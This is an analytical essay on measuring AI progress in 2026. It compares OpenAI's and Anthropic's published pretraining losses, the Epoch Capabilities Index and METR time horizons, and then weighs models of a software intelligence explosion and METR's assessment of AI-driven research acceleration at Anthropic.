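In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied in December with the losses of Anthropic's models, from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. Both wanted to help developers pace AI progress. Pachocki wanted common limits based on loss and other measurements, while Kaplan wanted a set of measures that gives more weight to capability after training.

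机器之心 gives many of the values, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
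| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable. Comparing the losses directly would make Claude 1, from 2023, look far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, and Faisal reports that Kaplan warns against doing so.

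Loss per token is hard to compare between models partly because they can use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a model's predictions for a passage have a total loss of 90. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.90 per token. A tokenizer with longer tokens might produce only 90, and equally good predictions would then average 1.00.

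OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer tokens. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall in loss look more sudden.

OpenAI uses code from its own repository as test text. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, members of the GPT-4.5 team explain that this code isn't on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it. They joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

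But code is only one kind of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *PALOMA*, a test covering many kinds of text, because researchers often assume without checking that perplexity on one kind carries over to the others. If OpenAI had put more code into its training mix, the loss on its codebase would have fallen faster than the model improved at everything else. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous pretraining work that may still bring gains.

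### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's estimate of the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The second line covers less than a year of models, so a wide range is to be expected.

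Anthropic's break is weaker. Its loss fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.04 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. This slightly overstates the change, because a company has its internal models for some time before it would release them. Among released models, up to Fable 5.2, the speed-up was smaller. According to Techkoll, METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear, and thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

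According to Techkoll, two capability indices, the ECI and METR's own, showed no matching change of pace at that time. Noise is unlikely to have hidden a large change. The ECI had been rising by about 15 points a year, so doubling that pace in February would have added nearly 12 extra points by November.

Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual research. They think models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. This fits OpenAI's history, in which loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but the ECI rose from 126 to 152. Longer reasoning is an obvious possible explanation for that rise. If gains from longer reasoning slowed just as loss began to fall faster, the index could have stayed on its old trend.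 Evaluators could test this by capping every model at the same number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that cap should rise faster in 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the loss curve without any speed-up in research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, in much these terms. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and it explains both the flat stretch before the break and Anthropic's smoother curve. It also suggests that the long-run average is a better guide than either slope. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.057 a year, roughly a third of the recent pace. But gw's account doesn't explain why the index failed to speed up.

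Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. A small dataset might represent code badly, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole fall in loss. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts all the losses in the same direction and affects the differences between models much less.

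METR's explanation and gw's may both be right. If so, OpenAI improved its models' reasoning while pretraining stalled, then improved pretraining while reasoning contributed less.

### How much compute a fall in loss represents

Converting the loss curve directly into effective compute requires the floor of the loss, which nobody knows for OpenAI's codebase. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among four weaknesses of the measure.

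The effect is enormous. Take OpenAI's loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.732 for its unreleased model, and assume that the reducible part falls as the 0.178th power of compute, as in the re-estimated Chinchilla formula:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4o | Reducible loss, unreleased model | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.432 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.232 | 20 times |
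| 0.6 | 0.304 | 0.132 | 110 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.032 | 33,000 times |

The exponent also comes from other text, so it may not apply to OpenAI's code. The published curve is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved, but it can't show how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

The same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in benchmark scores either. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and AECI rose by 4.8 points.

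A developer can also make loss look worse without making its product worse. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss is infinite. Kaplan mentions subtler ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this kind of manipulation costs a developer almost nothing.

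Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model that predicts text well has probably learned a lot, but one with a mediocre loss may still have become very capable through RL, as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An index has a different problem to solve. Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models, so no single test covers the whole period. Psychologists face the same difficulty when children of different ages take different tests, and Epoch AI borrows their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of mathematical ability that it built in this way:

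chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the slope, is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI uses the same idea with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Software fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

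Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 per point and difficulties of 150 and 170:

| Model's ability | Score on the older benchmark | Score on the newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 2% |
| 140 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 88% | 50% |

On either test, each additional point multiplies the odds of success by about 1.1, but the resulting change in the percentage chance of success varies along the scale.

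Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, so a point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models, not a quantity of intelligence. Treating the step from 130 to 140 as equal to the step from 170 to 180 assumes that scores follow this particular S-curve. Claims that progress on the index is steady or accelerating depend on the same assumption, but claims about which model ranks higher mostly do not.

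Even the ranking of models can be uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, Gemini 3 Flash 152.9 and GPT-5.2 152.0, but each score has an uncertainty interval about seven or eight points wide, equal to roughly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

Two versions of the same index can also give different estimates of progress. GPT-4o scores 128 on Epoch AI's version and 127 on Anthropic's (AECI), but Fable 5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's and almost 170 on Anthropic's. The gain between these models is therefore 34 points on Epoch AI's index and almost 43 on Anthropic's. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public ones, which may explain part of the difference. This also makes Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on AECI weak evidence that Anthropic's model is better.

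### Different fields and familiar tests

The ECI gives each model a single ability score, so it has to average over fields, and there is no single correct way to weight them. If model A is 10 points ahead of model B in mathematics and 6 points behind in software engineering, A leads by almost 5 points when mathematics gets two thirds of the weight, but B leads by a little under 1 when software engineering does. Likewise, a test of college mathematics alone would have ranked Gopher above Chinchilla, although Chinchilla did better on most MMLU subjects.

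Training aimed at particular skills makes the problem worse. If a developer trains a model on the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain, the index treats the higher scores as general ability because it represents ability as a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues found little sign that models do better on the benchmarks companies report than on those they don't. But their comparison would miss training that improves, for example, all contest mathematics but not legal research. Such training can make the index rise faster than general ability even if no developer cheats and no test question leaks.

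Epoch AI's report compared eight growth curves by how well each predicted later scores on four measures. Progress accelerated on three of them, the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines best described the scores on these three, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, a setting that recent RL training has not emphasised. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

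The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Those skills are also the easiest to train with RL. The agreement among the three measures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three could reflect the same targeted training.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. Hours are easier to understand than abstract units, but Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are misleading here. He used models' ECI scores to infer the length of task each model should complete 80% of the time, then compared these lengths with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For matched models, the inferred length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

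Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam attributes much of the gap to task selection, because benchmark authors need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier.

OpenAI's data come from its November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, which covers how unevenly coding agents perform in AI research. A September 2026 report with the same main title sounds far more optimistic. In it, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

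Both reports can be right, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take half an hour. The intern also works under human direction, and a person who corrects it along the way can keep a long task from failing.

Part of the gap between Naam's figure and OpenAI's internal data comes from his extrapolation. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about 7 hours. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours would then be about four times too long, and the gap would shrink from 133 times to about 34. METR had changed to new, harder tasks by then, so this is only a rough correction.

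Critics have also suggested to Naam that the ECI is the wrong starting point, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. The first two suggestions can't explain a 33-fold gap. At 2025 rates, the time horizon doubled for roughly every 6 points on the ECI, so the index would have to be wrong by almost 30 points to produce a 33-fold error. Anthropic's best unreleased model is only 10 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on AECI, which corresponds to about a threefold longer horizon. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data on its internal work, so outsiders can't check this directly.

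Impossible tasks could matter much more. Suppose a share q of real tasks must fail whatever their length, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If the remaining tasks follow the same rule as before, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of

0.2/(0.2 − q)

| Share of tasks that must fail | Reduction in the 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times |
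| 15% | 4 times |
| 18% | 10 times |
| 19.4% | 33 times |
| 20% or more | no task is short enough |

If 19.4% of tasks were bound to fail regardless of length, the 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.6. A 33-fold gap at 80% success may therefore reflect failures unrelated to task length, so it doesn't show that models are 33 times worse at real work. Comparing horizons at 50% success would help distinguish these two explanations.

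METR and OpenAI may also count human time differently. A METR researcher explains in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* that a month of work on METR's scale resembles the first project of a new hire with little background knowledge. An experienced OpenAI researcher might finish the same task much faster because they already know the code. If OpenAI's data use its own staff's times, the same task would count as shorter than it does on METR's scale.

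Standards of success also differ. A study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, covers code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. By that stricter standard, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only about half the time and would have no 80% horizon.

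METR's defenders therefore accept much of Naam's case. The same METR researcher writes that its tasks are quite different from real work because they are well-scoped and easy to score, and urges caution in extrapolating from them. The defenders argue that the measure still tracks change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

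This supports METR's trend on METR's tasks, but it doesn't address Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. A constant share of impossible tasks doesn't explain the slower growth, because it would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. People may have given agents harder assignments as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress, and OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Alternatively, progress on messy work may actually be slower. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

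### Claims that survive a change of measure

The best models of late 2026 are better than those of 2024 on every measure: loss, both versions of the index, and time horizon. Capability at a given amount of training compute has also risen, as measured by both loss and benchmarks. The benchmark evidence is stronger because outsiders rarely know both a model's loss and the compute used to train it.

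The size of the gain depends on the measure. o3 and GPT-4o have nearly the same pretraining loss, so o3's methods saved no compute by that measure. Matching o3's ECI score without those methods would have taken between 9 and 360 times as much pretraining compute. The measure can also change which of two models ranks higher, since GPT-4.5 is better than o3 by loss but worse by the ECI. The claim that progress sped up sharply in early 2026 holds for the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, holds weakly at best for Anthropic's, and fails for the ECI.

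A rate such as "ten times less compute each year" describes progress on a particular measure, and nobody can yet give the corresponding rate for real work. Calculating that rate would require both a model's training FLOP and its record on ordinary tasks. Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit on the training FLOP of most of its 2026 models but little about their internal performance. OpenAI has published internal performance data but not training FLOP.

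## What the claim implies for forecasts

To forecast capability from this claim, people project training compute and efficiency, multiply them to get effective compute, and convert that into capability. If compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years.

For the conversion, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* fits a line to models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and their training compute. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72:

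rise in ECI ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

A 225-fold increase would therefore add 35 points in two years, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The forecast looks reasonable, since the index has recently risen by about 31 points every two years. But the conversion from compute to points is unreliable, because the slope of 6.5 probably includes some gains from better methods. The same increase would add 16 points with the slope of the Llama 3.1 family and 45 with that of the Llama 2 family.

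Forecasts like this also contain less information than they seem to. Researchers mostly measure efficiency as the progress left over after accounting for compute, so adding the two trends back together largely reproduces the past trend in capability. Extending a straight line through past scores would give a similar answer with less work. Separating compute from efficiency becomes useful when one of them departs from its trend, for instance if compute stops growing or AI takes over the research.

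### If compute stops growing

On the efficiency reading, progress continues without more compute, and on the supply reading it soon stalls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a formula for each case, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

The second is the extreme case described earlier, in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, T is 100 and A is 10 and triples every year.

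| Year | A | Compute grows fivefold a year, either formula | Compute frozen, A × T | Compute frozen, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 225,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 3.4 million | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 51 million | 81,000 | 10,000 |

Both formulas measure capability in effective compute, and each e-fold increase in effective compute corresponds to 6.5 ECI points. Under the first formula, progress slows from about 18 points a year to 7. Under the second, the frozen developer gains 15 more points in total and then stops improving.

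While compute keeps growing, the two formulas give identical results, so even decades of data from that period cannot show which is right. They also agree for the first two years of the freeze. How long they continue to agree depends on how far A is below T at the start, which nobody knows. Experiments with old designs suggest that some of the largest savings grow with the size of the run, so the correct forecast is probably between the two.

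Both formulas also let A triple every year regardless of what happens to compute. That is optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the paper's model,

growth in efficiency = return to research × growth in research effort

with both growth rates in logarithms. The paper sets the return to 1 and has both staff and experimental compute growing about threefold a year. Suppose a third of the research budget pays for people and the rest for chips. If the chips stop growing and hiring continues, research effort grows by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, a year. Efficiency growth eventually slows to the same rate. Four years at that rate would improve the algorithms 4.3-fold instead of 81-fold.

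Even this calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly replace missing chips. If they mostly queue for the same machines, progress will slow further. O'Shei (2026) similarly argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI assistance lets engineers prepare a test in hours instead of days, but they still have to wait for time on a cluster. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran small tests. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that developers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions.

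A total freeze in compute is unlikely without a law or a war, because better models attract revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This feedback can also work in reverse, since investors who see slower progress may stop funding fourfold growth in spending. A forecaster who projects compute and efficiency separately can miss that a slowdown in one may slow the other.

### When AI does the research

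A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software without more hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this could happen once AI automates AI research. Better software would let the same chips do more research, and the extra research might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

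Whether it does depends on the return to research, usually written r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips do twice as much research per month, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

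If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

An r of 1.07 meets the definition of an explosion, but for years the result would be hard to tell from steady exponential growth. An r of 2 would produce dramatic growth, but the tenth doubling would have to take only eight days. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks toward zero. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, this cannot happen, however large the improvements. A company that needs weeks to train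 and test a model would reach such a minimum well before the tenth doubling.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In his model, AI takes over one task after another, and an explosion needs two kinds of progress:

- Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of inference compute produces on tasks that AI can already do. If it stalls, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.
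- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it stalls, the humans doing the remaining tasks hold everything up.

Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that AI's output per unit of compute has grown 2.51-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown 2.36-fold:

efficiency return = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 = 1.07

He measures capability with METR's time horizons. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute, he gets a return of 3.45, so capability is probably improving fast enough. But the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

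Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the efficiency return fell short. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges himself and the data describe the past.

Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for his other five inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. One of his four sources counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, which amount to 9% a year. Using that source alone would give an efficiency return of 0.1, while using Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold annual gain for training would give 2.7.

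The model leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to work on, except as a gain in efficiency. The first omission makes an explosion look too likely, and the second may make one look too unlikely.

### Whether growing runs have inflated the returns

Researchers estimated these returns from years in which training runs kept getting larger. Scale-dependent methods may therefore have inflated the returns, and an explosion on fixed hardware would not get that help. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from only a few months or a year before. He illustrates this with invented numbers:

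1. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026, which uses new methods, with 3 × 10^25.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3.
3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company also tests the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

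The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models. It would be much larger if the company had credited a method from 2020 with everything it saved after a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

Even so, a modest correction can push estimated returns below the threshold of 1. Returns depend on the logarithm of the gain, and ln 2.5 is 24% less than ln 3.3. Reducing a return of 1.5 by 24% leaves it at 1.14, but the same reduction takes 1.07 to 0.81. Davidson's argument therefore reassures someone who already thinks returns are high, but is of little help if they are near the threshold.

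He is also guessing how companies measure their progress. His defence does not apply to published estimates of r that use studies covering many years, such as the 2012–2023 study of language models, because the bias should be largest in those studies. He asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would settle this part of the dispute.

A harder problem is that Davidson's correction measures how well the 2026 methods work in a smaller run, but not whether the company would have found them without larger runs. If the Chicago team is right about how the biggest advances came about, holding compute fixed would also reduce the number of discoveries. In Davidson's favour, a company entering an intelligence explosion in 2027 would already have enough chips for many experiments that were impossible in 2020. It could test methods that show their benefits at 10^26 FLOP, but could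 not easily test those that show them only at 10^28.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that experts disagree widely about how much a million excellent AI researchers would accelerate progress, and that experiments are the best way to learn more. One experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. If teams with more labour but no extra chips made little more progress, the case for an explosion would weaken considerably.

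### Whether AI already helps enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much more productive AI research has to become each time models improve. In effect, its condition is that software progress must add research effort at least as fast as companies used to by hiring people and buying chips.

If efficiency triples every year, software adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 ECI points, a year. Research inputs had also been tripling every year, which is an increase of 1.10 in natural log terms. To match that growth, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 0.15 in log terms, or roughly 15%.

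The paper compares this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Even that is probably too high, because people overestimate such gains and research needs chips as well as engineers.

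The conclusion again depends on the efficiency rate. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the threshold would be 7%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But the tenfold rate does not fit well with the paper's other inputs. Combined with fivefold compute growth, it would raise the ECI by 25 points a year, far more than the measured rise.

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) but reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his other inputs match the paper's, his result implies that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That range overlaps with the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

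Naam argues that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more people and chips. If so, AI assistance may only offset the growing difficulty of the work. This is a good reason not to infer an intelligence explosion just because AI writes most of a company's code. In September 2026, Naam wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but allowed that he might be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have.

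Estimates of the productivity gain vary widely. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the gain was fourfold. A literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helps as much as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

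### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

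The public evidence for METR's estimate that the pace has doubled is AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

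METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, a finding Mowshowitz highlights, but much of the evidence for this is also missing from the public version.

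Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic went public and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. Anthropic benefited from appearing to make fast progress then, but the same finding also brought it close to a threshold in its own safety policy, which is reached when AI doubles the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as part of the same work, calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

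If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Capability depends on compute as well as methods. If compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
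2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute gets no extra boost, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows with time. She puts it at about 10-fold by now.

Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits, but staff reports are the weakest kind of evidence here. The first step also implies very fast efficiency growth. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency had been growing threefold, effective compute was growing 15-fold a year. Doubling the pace raises that to 225-fold, so efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. Either Anthropic's methods are improving that quickly, or AECI is rising partly for reasons that extra compute could not easily reproduce, such as training aimed at the tested skills.

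Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data don't establish that it will, because a pace that doubles once and then holds steady would produce much the same scores over twelve months as the early part of a compounding acceleration. Even so, an apparent doubling at one company by October 2026 makes the odds from an earlier METR survey look low. When METR asked in August 2025 whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

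### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported no such speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

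In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have meant that AI helps a lot, which is compatible with a steady index if each improvement is harder than the last. The October report is stronger evidence because it describes measurements. It also shows that having AI write most of the code doesn't guarantee faster progress, and that METR's finding may not hold for the whole industry.

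### Lambert's limits

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to speed up research a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. This work suits AI because the results are easy to measure, for instance in tokens per second or cost per answer. But many of the gains are limited. A training run that uses 35% of its chips' peak speed can become at most 2.9 times faster through better engineering. Lambert thinks companies will capture the easy savings within a few years, and that larger ones will then require designing chips and models together, which takes longer. His earlier *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) argued that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a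 fast takeoff.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this possibility as a growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 10 times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it 1,000 times as efficient only cuts the total to just over 50. Progress is rapid at first, then slows as the part that AI cannot improve comes to take up nearly all the compute.

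Some experimental evidence supports this. METR gave agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns to spending on human labour. The experiment tested agents from mid-2026 on one task, and better agents may level off later.

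Lambert is less sceptical than his title suggests. He thinks AI could automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the work on architecture and data selection for today's kind of model. Most of the measured savings in compute came from those areas. His conclusion therefore also depends on automated research continuing to refine the current kind of model and not finding a fundamentally better one. That is plausible, but his evidence about engineering doesn't establish it.

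Even if efficiency accelerates, the wider effects could lag. The paper distinguishes the narrow capabilities that help AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. Programs can check whether a training method is faster or a mathematical proof is correct, whereas feedback on most office work is slower and less clear. A forecaster could therefore predict effective compute correctly and still be wrong by years about when AI will do most people's jobs.
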